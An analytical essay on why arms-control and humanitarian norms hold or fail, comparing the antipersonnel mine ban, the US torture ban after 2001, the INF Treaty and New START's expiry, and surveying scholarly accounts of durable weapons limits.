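### Two accounts of why outsiders changed

Bower's explanation, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, concentrates on the treaty. He argues that treaties are part of a wider social system that puts pressure on members and non-parties alike. A non-party has no legal duty to obey, but it still deals with members in alliances and at the United Nations, and they expect it to explain itself. He considers the mine ban a hard case for this theory, since the leading military powers opposed it and nobody could force them to comply. Members changed their behaviour without a great power to enforce the rule, and so did the United States.

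Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and sympathetic members of Congress looked for gaps between what American officials said and what they did, and used them to draw the officials into a debate that lasted decades. Once Clinton had called for the elimination of mines, his officials had to explain why the United States still needed them. They answered that American mines switched themselves off and so did not cause the humanitarian crisis. In doing so, they conceded that persistent mines were the problem, and in 2004 even an administration hostile to the treaty agreed to give them up. In 2009 and again in 2021, a new administration first kept its predecessor's policy, then met a public outcry and promised a fuller review. Both reviews brought American policy closer to the treaty. In 2010, 68 senators endorsed the idea of joining, one more than needed to approve a treaty, but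 Obama never asked them to vote.

According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his 2017 book, Bower warns that some states outside the ban prefer legal arrangements that would narrow the permitted uses of antipersonnel mines without banning them. A 1996 protocol on mines does this, and the United States, China, India and Pakistan have all accepted it.

Richard Price puts more weight on stigma. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) he argues that campaigners taught governments to see mines as a moral problem, when most had thought of them as ordinary equipment. They did this partly by linking the new demand to accepted rules, such as the duty to spare civilians and the ban on poison gas. They also demanded that governments justify mines in public, which shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to keep them. The stigma made it embarrassing for governments to own mines as well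 as to use them.

The two accounts are compatible but imply different timing. If the treaty was the main cause, outsiders should have changed their policies after 1997. The American export ban of 1992 and Clinton's speech of 1994 came before that, which favours Price's account. The 2014 and 2022 policies fit Bower's better, because both presidents measured their limits against the treaty's terms and presented them as steps towards it.

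### Had mines simply lost their use?

Bower and Price may be explaining why armies gave up a weapon they no longer wanted, and there is good evidence for this. In 2002 congressional auditors reported that American forces had scattered about 118,000 mines in the Gulf War, nearly a quarter of them antipersonnel. The auditors found no military records showing that the mines had killed Iraqi soldiers or slowed them down, and some American commanders had avoided using them for fear of endangering their own troops. In 1996 fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander in that war, told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

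The wars the United States fought after 1991 also gave it little use for mines, which mainly help an army hold ground. Its forces were usually attacking, bombing from the air or fighting insurgents. In 2003 they took antipersonnel mines to the Gulf for the invasion of Iraq but left them in storage, as a fast-moving army probably would have done even without a norm against them. American restraint followed the mines' military value quite closely, and Washington insisted on keeping the option only in Korea, where it expected to defend a fixed line.

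The low military value of mines explains the other evidence less well. The United States could have kept selling mines abroad even if its own troops had no use for them, so their uselessness to American troops cannot explain why it stopped. Finland's decision is even harder to explain this way. The country has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and its army had long planned to defend it with mines, but Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. Finnish leaders had other reasons to join, including pressure from European partners, but those partners applied pressure only because they thought mines were wrong.

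The norm probably also lowered the value of mines to the United States. Soldiers who do not train with a weapon cannot use it well, and the United States has spent over $2 billion since the late 1990s on research into alternatives. Truman's dislike of the atomic bomb similarly affected planning for its use in Korea. So neither explanation is complete. The norm seems to have worked for the United States mainly because it had little to lose by giving up mines, but it also worked for a while for Finland, which had much to lose.

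### What the war in Ukraine changed

Russia has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine since February 2022. In the summer of 2023, its minefields, many kilometres deep in places, did much to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. Much of that effect came from antivehicle mines, which the treaty permits, but the antipersonnel mines made it dangerous for Ukrainian engineers to clear a path on foot.

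Antipersonnel mines then became more useful because tactics changed. Drones had become so good at destroying armoured vehicles that Russian troops increasingly attacked in small groups on foot, which antivehicle mines do not stop. Lloyd Austin, the American secretary of defense, gave this reason in November 2024 for sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines. The Biden administration announced a second delivery that December and called the shipments a "limited exception", although its own 2022 policy had ruled them out. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the deliveries as an apparent reversal of the 1992 moratorium. Ukraine, as a member of the treaty, had promised never to acquire these weapons.

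Drones can also drop mines on roads behind enemy lines, where nobody expects them, and small workshops can print the casings. But drones have weakened the case for mines too, because an operator who can see a soldier and attack him directly has an alternative that the treaty permits and that did not exist in 1997. The marginal military value of antipersonnel mines has probably risen for a country facing mass infantry attacks, though nobody has published good figures that separate their effect from that of drones, artillery and antivehicle mines. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations rejected any claim that the mines' military usefulness outweighs the harm to civilians. That position is harder to defend after 2023 than it was when the treaty was signed.

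### Outsiders that stopped holding back

Russia never joined the ban on antipersonnel mines, so it broke no treaty on them by laying them in Ukraine. It did violate the norm against using them, and it broke other rules of war where its mines endangered civilians indiscriminately. Its conduct does not fit Bower's theory well, since other states' expectations seem to have mattered little once the Russian army had long lines to defend. Iran and North Korea, which also have not joined the ban, have laid antipersonnel mines along their borders, and Iran has advertised them for export.

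The United States has removed its rules on antipersonnel mines, but nobody has shown that it has used them again. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed a memo rescinding the 2022 policy. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the memo allows non-persistent mines without geographic limits and leaves the decision to regional commanders. This returns the United States roughly to its 2020 position, except that it has now broken its own export moratorium and, within four months of the memo, was at war in a place where it could use mines.

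On 26 March 2026, photographs appeared online of metal objects, slightly larger than tuna cans, in a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Iranian media said that aircraft had dropped them and that they had killed at least one person. Three weapons experts told the investigative group Bellingcat that the objects looked like American BLU-91/B antivehicle mines, and four specialists consulted by the Washington Post agreed, according to TRT World (2026). American aircraft scatter these mines from a bomb system called Gator, and Bellingcat knew of no other party to the war that had it. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an online archive in which specialists identify weapons from pictures, notes that one of the mines has a square adaptor, which indicates that it was dropped from the air.

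*Landmine Monitor 2026* says that American forces "may have used antivehicle mines" from Gator in or near populated areas of Iran (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Washington has neither confirmed nor denied this. In *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, CBS News reports that it could not independently verify the images and that the American military command for the region declined to comment. The command did publish a photograph of an F-16 carrying bomb casings that might have held such mines, but several other weapons use the same kind of casing.

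The evidence that the United States used antipersonnel mines in Iran is much weaker than the evidence that it used antivehicle mines, the only type identified there. But a standard Gator bomb holds 72 antivehicle mines and 22 antipersonnel mines to keep people from clearing the others. The United States wanted to keep this kind of mixed weapon out of the ban in Oslo. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) therefore asked him whether the United States had dropped antipersonnel mines too. If it had not, its record of not using them since 2002 would still stand.

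News reports can easily miss this distinction. The National (2026), for example, lists the United States as "possibly" a new user of mines beside Iran, North Korea and Russia, but doesn't mention that the suspected American mines are of a type the treaty allows. The legal category makes less difference to people in the village. Richard Weir, a weapons specialist at Human Rights Watch, told CBS News that the BLU-91/B can self-destruct hours or days after landing, when anyone might be standing beside it.

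### Members that left and a member that broke the rules

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. They gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires, so it no longer bound them.

The treaty's withdrawal rules may have hurried them. A withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, because the drafters wanted the ban to apply when states were most tempted to drop it. A government that expects an invasion and wants the option of using mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, even if it might never want the mines themselves. Estonia said in 2025 that it had no plans to acquire any.

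Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, with production possibly starting by the end of 2026, and Polish officials have talked of exporting some to allies. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines since it began, so Poland's planned purchase would equal over a quarter of that. Finland plans to start making one million mines in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty.

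The five departures illustrate the risk Simmons and Jo describe, that supporters may all face the same temptation at the same time. They also show the advantage of spreading support widely, since most members do not border Russia and have not left. Those members reacted mildly, however. At their meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

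Ukraine is still a member, and its legal position is worse. It could not withdraw because of the war, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members ruled that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Responsible Statecraft reports that dozens of countries spoke against the suspension.

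The evidence of Ukrainian violations has become firmer. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines saw "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, though the scale was unclear. The 2026 report says that Ukraine is using and producing them, including mines that are 3D-printed or dropped by drones. Ukraine has an obvious reason, since Russia uses them every day. But the treaty's members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", even if an enemy does.

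The members called the suspension unlawful even though most of them sympathize with Ukraine, which is a good sign by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test. They have not stopped the mine-laying, and it is hard to see how they could without weakening a country that is defending itself.

### What still holds in 2026

The treaty had 162 members when *Landmine Monitor 2026* came out in November. Since the previous edition, which counted 166, Lebanon had joined and five states had left. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed twelve non-parties as producers of antipersonnel mines. Four of them, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be producing or developing mines, and the other eight had not ruled it out.

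Casualty figures are a poor measure of the norm, because many of the victims were killed or injured by mines laid years ago or by unexploded shells, which the treaty does not cover. Armed groups that have signed no ban also make many of the mines, and improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. In 2025, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, and 84 per cent of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines among the causes. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, slightly fewer than the year before. Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than half. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes one of the casualty report's authors, who attributes the Syrian increase to people returning home after the war.

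The number of governments that lay antipersonnel mines is a better measure of whether states still hold back. The 2026 report lists Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and could not establish who was responsible in some other places, including the border between Thailand and Cambodia. Five is up from one in 2021 but still only a third of the number in 1999. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea, which are outside the treaty and have hostile neighbours, are not among the five. The norm may partly explain their restraint, but none of them has recently had to stop a large infantry invasion.

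Lebanon's decision to join is better evidence, because it joined during a conflict, while the five European states were leaving for fear of one. Lebanon has less to lose, since mines could not help its army hold off a stronger neighbour. It also has a great deal of contaminated land and can now ask other members for help in clearing it. Norway gave up more by staying, because it is the only NATO member with a land border with Russia that is still in the treaty.

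## Two norms that gave way: the United States ban on torture and the INF Treaty

Five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty openly, after giving the required notice. The United States left the 1987 INF Treaty on missiles the same way in 2019, after accusing Russia for years of breaking it. But it departed from the ban on torture after 2001 while its officials kept saying that the United States did not torture and government lawyers secretly redefined the word.

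### What the torture ban covered before 2001

The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that a public official intentionally inflicts or consents to, for purposes such as getting information. The convention allows no exception for war or any other emergency. The United States helped draft it and ratified it in 1994. Congress also made torture by American officials abroad a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death if the victim dies. In a 1999 report to the UN committee that monitors the convention, the US government wrote that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture".

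The ban allowed no exceptions, but its definition was vague about how much pain counts as "severe". The convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, but in weaker terms. When the United States ratified the convention, it added its own reading of mental suffering, which counted as torture only if it involved "prolonged mental harm" from a short list of causes, such as a threat of imminent death. A government that wanted to use harsh methods could therefore argue that they were not severe enough to be torture, instead of claiming an exception.

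### How lawyers narrowed the word

In *Breaking the Ban*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) identify three main arguments in the memoranda that US government lawyers wrote in 2002 and 2003. The lawyers argued that the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners in war, did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan. They also defined torture very narrowly and claimed that the president could override the laws against it.

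The narrow definition comes from a memorandum of 1 August 2002 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed it. Under the memo, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The lawyers took this wording from a health benefits law that uses it to describe a medical emergency. Mental harm had to last for months or years. An interrogator also had to intend the severe pain, so one who only knew it would follow might be innocent.

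A second memo of the same date applied the definition to Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner the CIA believed was a senior al-Qaeda figure. The lawyers approved ten methods, including sleep deprivation, confinement in a small box and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face so he feels he is drowning. They accepted that waterboarding amounted to a threat of imminent death, but concluded that it was not torture because American soldiers who had undergone it in training had not suffered lasting harm. Those soldiers, however, knew that their instructors would not kill them. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

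The lawyers' effort is some evidence that the ban still mattered to officials. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran Bybee's office, wrote that the administration had been "strangled by law", as quoted in *The lawyers' war*, a study of how officials legalized torture. Interrogators would not have needed written protection from prosecution if nobody had taken the ban seriously, but getting that protection also made it easier to go ahead with torture.

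Schmidt and Sikkink call the American policy "covert validity contestation", meaning a hidden attack on the rule itself. A dispute about whether waterboarding counts as torture looks like a dispute about how to apply the rule, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider harmless. But Schmidt and Sikkink seem right, mainly because the third argument would let the president override the ban in wartime. A ban with that exception is no longer absolute, however torture is defined.

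### How the practice became known

Outsiders had little chance of seeing violations as they happened. The CIA held prisoners at secret sites in several countries and hid them from the Red Cross. The Washington Post reported in December 2002 that American interrogators were using harsh methods on terrorism suspects, but the story had little effect. The public paid attention in April 2004, when CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq that was not part of the CIA programme. Somebody leaked Bybee's memo to the press that June, and the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks.

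In November 2005 The Washington Post revealed the CIA's secret prisons in eastern Europe. The CIA destroyed its videotapes of interrogations the same month. President George W. Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006, four years after it began.

Stimmer points out in *The Politics of International Norms* that a state is limited in how far it can interpret a norm to suit itself, because it needs others to accept its reading. The Bush administration avoided this test for two years by keeping its memo secret. Once the memo was public, hardly anyone would defend defining torture by comparison with organ failure. A replacement memo of December 2004 dropped that definition and called torture abhorrent, but noted in a footnote that the methods the same office had already approved were still lawful. While the practice continued, Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, told Europeans that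 the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". Schmidt and Sikkink date the end of the practice to late 2007.

### What the Senate committee found

CIA staff and the politicians above them thought they would gain information that could stop another attack. The foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) describes how real the fear was in late 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists a week after the attacks of 11 September.

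The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a 6,700-page study. Only a summary of about 500 pages has been made public. The CIA had held 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the government's own standard for detention, and had used its harsh methods on at least 39. The committee found that the methods were more brutal than the CIA had admitted. It also found, as Calabresi (2014) reported in TIME, that the agency had managed the programme badly and misrepresented it to the White House.

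The committee checked twenty cases that the CIA had cited as successes of the programme and rejected the agency's account of every one. In some, the prisoner had given the information before interrogators used force. Seven of the 39 prisoners gave no intelligence at all. Others gave false confessions and made up information, and the programme produced no useful intelligence about imminent attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations*.

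Former CIA officials and the committee's Republican members disagreed, arguing that the programme had produced much of the information that the Bush and Obama administrations used against al-Qaeda's leaders, and the Republicans published a dissent of more than 100 pages, as Fortune (2014) reported. The critics fairly complained that the committee did not interview the officials involved. A criminal investigation was under way, and the CIA would not compel its employees to speak, so the staff relied on transcripts of earlier interviews. In its own response, the CIA accepted many criticisms of its management and said that nobody could know whether ordinary questioning would have produced the same information.

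That last point is true for some prisoners, but it does not apply to cases in which the information came before the coercion. It also sets a low standard for a programme whose defenders had called it indispensable. Before September 2001, the CIA had concluded from its own experience that coercion does "not produce intelligence" and "will probably result in false answers", but its leaders ignored this. A practice's low military value protects the norm against it only if decision-makers still believe the value is low when they are frightened.

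### How the United States restored the rule

Congress and two administrations rebuilt the ban in stages, and each stage closed a gap that the one before had left:

| Year | Step | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The Justice Department withdraws Bybee's memo | The CIA keeps its approved methods |
| 2005 | The Detainee Treatment Act bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody and limits the military to the methods in the Army Field Manual | The CIA can go beyond the manual; officials who relied on legal advice gain a defence in court |
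| 2009 | President Obama closes the CIA's prisons and limits every agency to the manual | A later president can cancel the order |
| 2015 | Congress makes the manual binding on every agency | The government can revise the manual, though not to allow force or threats of force |

John McCain, a Republican senator whom the North Vietnamese had tortured when he was a prisoner of war, led the effort in both 2005 and 2015. The Senate passed his 2005 amendment by 90 votes to 9, and Bush signed it but stated that he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, warned in her foreword that a future president could overturn Obama's order "with the stroke of a pen". The Senate approved the 2015 law by 78 to 21.

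The 2015 law still governed American interrogations in 2026. Donald Trump had promised in his 2016 campaign to bring back methods "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and in 2017 his staff drafted an order in that direction. Schmidt and Sikkink credit resistance from the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment with stopping it. There is no public evidence that his second administration has revived the CIA programme.

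The law on interrogation methods does not cover how other governments treat people the United States hands over to them. In March 2025 the administration sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, and Human Rights Watch later reported that guards there had tortured them. The convention forbids sending anyone to a country where they are likely to face torture, so the transfers raise a different question about American compliance than the memos did.

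### Did the norm regress?

In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) argues that the Bush administration's "norm revisionists" presented torture as a necessary tool until Americans accepted it as normal. Because this happened quickly in a country with a long constitutional tradition, he concludes that norms people take for granted may be shallow and will decay if nobody defends them. According to Duck of Minerva, he adds a stage to Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle in which the process reverses.

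American opinion supports him. In 2014 the philosopher Christopher Kutz also judged that the norm against torture was probably dead in American policy, and *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Kutz, treats polls in which most Americans accept torture in limited cases as the best evidence for this view. The votes of 2005 and 2015 count against it, since large bipartisan majorities in Congress defended the ban. But the government refused to punish anyone in authority, and no senior official went on trial in the United States, which is harder to reconcile with a full recovery of the norm.

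McKeown found that most of the world still thought the ban was right, but he feared that further torture by liberal states could put it in crisis abroad too. Schmidt and Sikkink tested whether the American example had spread. They found that no state had left any of the three treaties against torture, and that more than forty had joined the UN convention after 2000. Governments had rarely objected to each other's reservations to the convention before 2000, but 26 countries formally objected afterwards, including to US reservations. Leaked American diplomatic cables show that allies complained in private for years, and that the Dutch delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for almost two and a half years, partly because they feared that prisoners they took would end up at Guantanamo Bay.

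Even governments that tortured people upheld the rule against torture in public. China, Iran, Syria and others used the American record to argue that Washington had no right to lecture them, but none claimed that torture was acceptable. This is weak evidence that they believed in the norm, but the norm survived in the sense that other states still called torture a violation.

Governments' behaviour changed more than their words. Human rights researchers score each country's use of torture every year, and the world average stayed roughly level after 2000. But forty governments had helped the CIA by seizing suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners for it. Their scores were no worse than those of other countries before 2001, but became worse afterwards. When an American official raised abuses in the Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament answered that the world had changed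 since 11 September and compared his government's conduct to Guantanamo.

Schmidt and Sikkink think these governments took their work with the CIA as permission to torture. Some of them were also fighting armed groups, which could have raised torture anyway. The democracies among the forty did not get worse, which Schmidt and Sikkink attribute to officials' fear of courts. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a suspect in Milan. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for the CIA's treatment of a man at Skopje airport, which it said "amounted to torture", and it later ruled against Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Italy. European governments had a practical reason to keep the old definition of torture, because their own judges would apply it to them.

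### What the INF Treaty banned

In the INF Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, but not missiles fired from ships or aircraft.

The Americans had first proposed a complete ban in 1981. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that hawkish officials sometimes need to look interested in arms control to get money for new weapons from Congress, and that this was one motive for the proposal. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev's government surprised the Americans by accepting. A total ban turned out to be easier to verify than a ceiling, because inspectors needed to find only one missile to establish a violation.

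By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. They blew up, burned, crushed or launched the missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty allowed each side to keep the nuclear warheads and reuse the material.

The two governments also exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors could visit the listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. American inspectors lived outside the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. They measured containers leaving the plant and could X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors lived outside a factory in Utah. All of this ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, as its terms provided. The ban itself had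 no end date, but after 2001 each side depended on its own satellites and spies to check on the other.

### The missile whose range nobody could show

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia first said that it did not know which missile Washington meant, and then that the 9M729 was legal because it could fly only 480 kilometres.

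A missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which an observer cannot judge well from outside. The 9M729 also closely resembled a legal cruise missile for the Iskander, a Russian short-range system. The treaty gave Russia another way to hide the range, because it allowed tests of ship- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land if those launchers were used only for tests. According to an account US intelligence published in November 2018, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and separately from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

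In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow and restated the missile's range. American and other NATO officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it parked. Russia had its own complaints, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO's foreign ministers had already sided with Washington in December 2018, but for the first four years of the dispute, allies had to trust an accusation whose evidence they could not fully publish or test.

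Stronger evidence came after the treaty had ended. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the American accusation was right.

Russia's gain is less obvious. By 2015 its navy could hit the same targets with cruise missiles fired from ships, which the treaty allowed, though launch trucks are cheaper than ships and easier to hide. Russian leaders had also complained since at least 2007 that China, Iran, India and Pakistan were building missiles that Russia could not have. Perkovich suggests Russia may have thought the military balance had turned against it since 1987, and argues that a disadvantaged party will cheat or leave unless the others help restore the balance. He also thinks cheating is less risky for a government without opposition parties or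 a free press to expose it.

### The American exit and China's missiles

The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and Russia suspended the treaty the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres, using a launcher from the same family as those in Romania that Russia had complained about.

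The United States gave Russia's violation as the legal reason for leaving the INF Treaty, but when Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw, he also named China, which had never joined. The commander of American forces in the Pacific had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would break the treaty if China were a member. American forces had no comparable missiles on land in Asia. It is unclear whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had destroyed its 9M729 missiles, but the Chinese missiles would still have been a reason to leave.

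Perkovich writes that Russia tends to cheat on agreements while the United States tends to withdraw from them. His main American examples are the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the nuclear agreement with Iran, and in both cases the other side was complying. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty is easier to defend because Russia was violating limits that the United States still observed, but it also released Russia from those limits.

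### What both sides have deployed since

After the treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of these ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed this moratorium because, in its view, Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729, which was the same point the two sides had disputed under the treaty.

In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there afterward. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, with non-nuclear warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Asia and Europe. Belarus received Oreshnik missiles in December, and Russia fired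 another at western Ukraine in January 2026.

The United States had promised Germany similar weapons, with deployments starting in 2026. Fair Observer's *Filling the European Capability Hole Left by American Decisions* reports that Trump decided not to send the unit that would have operated them. Germany's defence ministry said in May that there had been no "definitive cancellation", according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought there was hardly any chance of getting them because the Americans were short of them too. The United States had fired about 1,000 ship-launched Tomahawks at Iran. So it held back in Europe in 2026 more because of a weapons shortage and a political quarrel than because of any norm.

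At the July 2026 NATO summit in Ankara, Germany agreed with the United States to buy Tomahawk missiles of its own, according to *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA* (Bulleri, 2026). Newsbeast reports a planned cost of almost 3.4 billion euros, including Typhon launchers. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed more than 400 ground-launched Tomahawks, including some that had been based in West Germany.

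### The expiry of New START

New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces, outlived the INF Treaty by six and a half years. The 2010 agreement limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped the required data exchanges, though both governments said they were still keeping to the limits.

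New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two largest nuclear arsenals then had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). His officials insisted that any new agreement must include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, and China refuses to negotiate limits while it is so far behind.

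The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides agreed that talks should start as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

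On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement. They promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no date for this and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. As of December 2026, nothing had replaced New START.

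### Secret reinterpretation and open exit

The CIA's interrogators and the Russian missile force each broke a rule in secret while their governments claimed to follow it, and in neither case did anyone have a right to inspect the relevant sites. The torture memos stayed secret for two years. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about six years after the first suspected tests, and published a detailed account of them more than four years later. A clear limit did not help much when outsiders could not see whether an act crossed it.

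In both cases, the government that abandoned the rule also pointed to others who were not bound by it. American officials argued that al-Qaeda ignored the laws of war, and both Washington and Moscow complained about the missiles of countries outside the treaty. The argument is much stronger for missiles, because a country that disarms while its rivals do not gives up some military power, whereas al-Qaeda's crimes did not make torture a better way to get information.

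The two norms differ most in what it took to repair them. The torture ban requires each state to restrain its own officials, whatever other states do, so Congress could restore it without an agreement with any other country. Other states had their own laws, courts and reputations to protect, and they kept using the old meaning of "torture" while American lawyers were changing it. The INF Treaty had only two active parties that mattered, and each had promised restraint in return for the other's. Once Russia had broken the limit and the United States had left, no third state could preserve the treaty, and neither country could restore it alone.

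The memos redefining torture did damage that the American exit from the INF Treaty did not, because they gave later governments a way to keep a prohibition on paper while permitting what it forbids. Some copied the vocabulary. In 2014, after an alleged coup attempt, the government of Comoros subjected detainees to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", and its ministers said that enemy combatants did not have the same protection as citizens. By contrast, nobody disputes what the INF Treaty banned, and Putin could use its range limits to define his moratorium in 2019.

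## Which features separate the norms that lasted from those that did not

The INF Treaty set its limits in kilometres and still failed, so a norm needs more than a clear rule to last. Several scholars have compared larger sets of cases to find out what else matters, and their lists overlap a good deal.

### The features scholars have proposed

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reviews the history of weapons limits to judge which military uses of AI states might agree to restrict. In their scheme, a limit's success depends on whether states want it and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel wounds, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the political order or provoking an arms race. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states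 can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part.

A weapon's military value usually matters more than the suffering it causes in determining whether a norm against it lasts. Lamberth and Scharre note that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons while nine states keep nuclear ones. In a longer paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth warn against overstating this. Even the threat of gas gives an army a real advantage, because it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks that restrict their view and breathing and spoil their aim, but most armies have done without it.

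Their scheme builds on work by two legal scholars. One of them, Sean Watts, lists six properties of a weapon that affect whether states can regulate it. Effective weapons, widely deployed weapons and weapons whose wounds military hospitals can treat all tend to be harder to regulate, while notorious ones are easier. New weapons have a mixed record. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.

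Rebecca Crootof, who studied only outright bans, lists eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds. Like Watts, she gives great weight to a weapon's effectiveness, and she adds that a weapon is especially hard to ban if nothing else can do its job. Bans are more likely to succeed if they are narrow and clearly worded, or if they follow an earlier treaty on the same weapon. She considers public campaigns helpful but "far from decisive". She also looks at which states join as well as how many, because a ban achieves little if the weapon's makers and users ignore it.

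Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, start from norms that disappeared and argue that a challenge succeeds only if the challengers are stronger than the states defending the norm. After a successful challenge, a vague norm in a stable environment survives in a narrower form because the challengers can reinterpret it, while a precise norm in a changing environment dies because it leaves no room for reinterpretation. Most other writers treat precision only as an advantage.

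### Reciprocity in 48 wars

The political scientist James Morrow collected far more cases than anyone else, covering 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of his later book, he scored how often and how seriously each side broke the rules on nine subjects, such as gas, prisoners of war and aerial bombing. Of the 947 scores based on evidence about the war in question, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 27 per cent showed frequent major violations.

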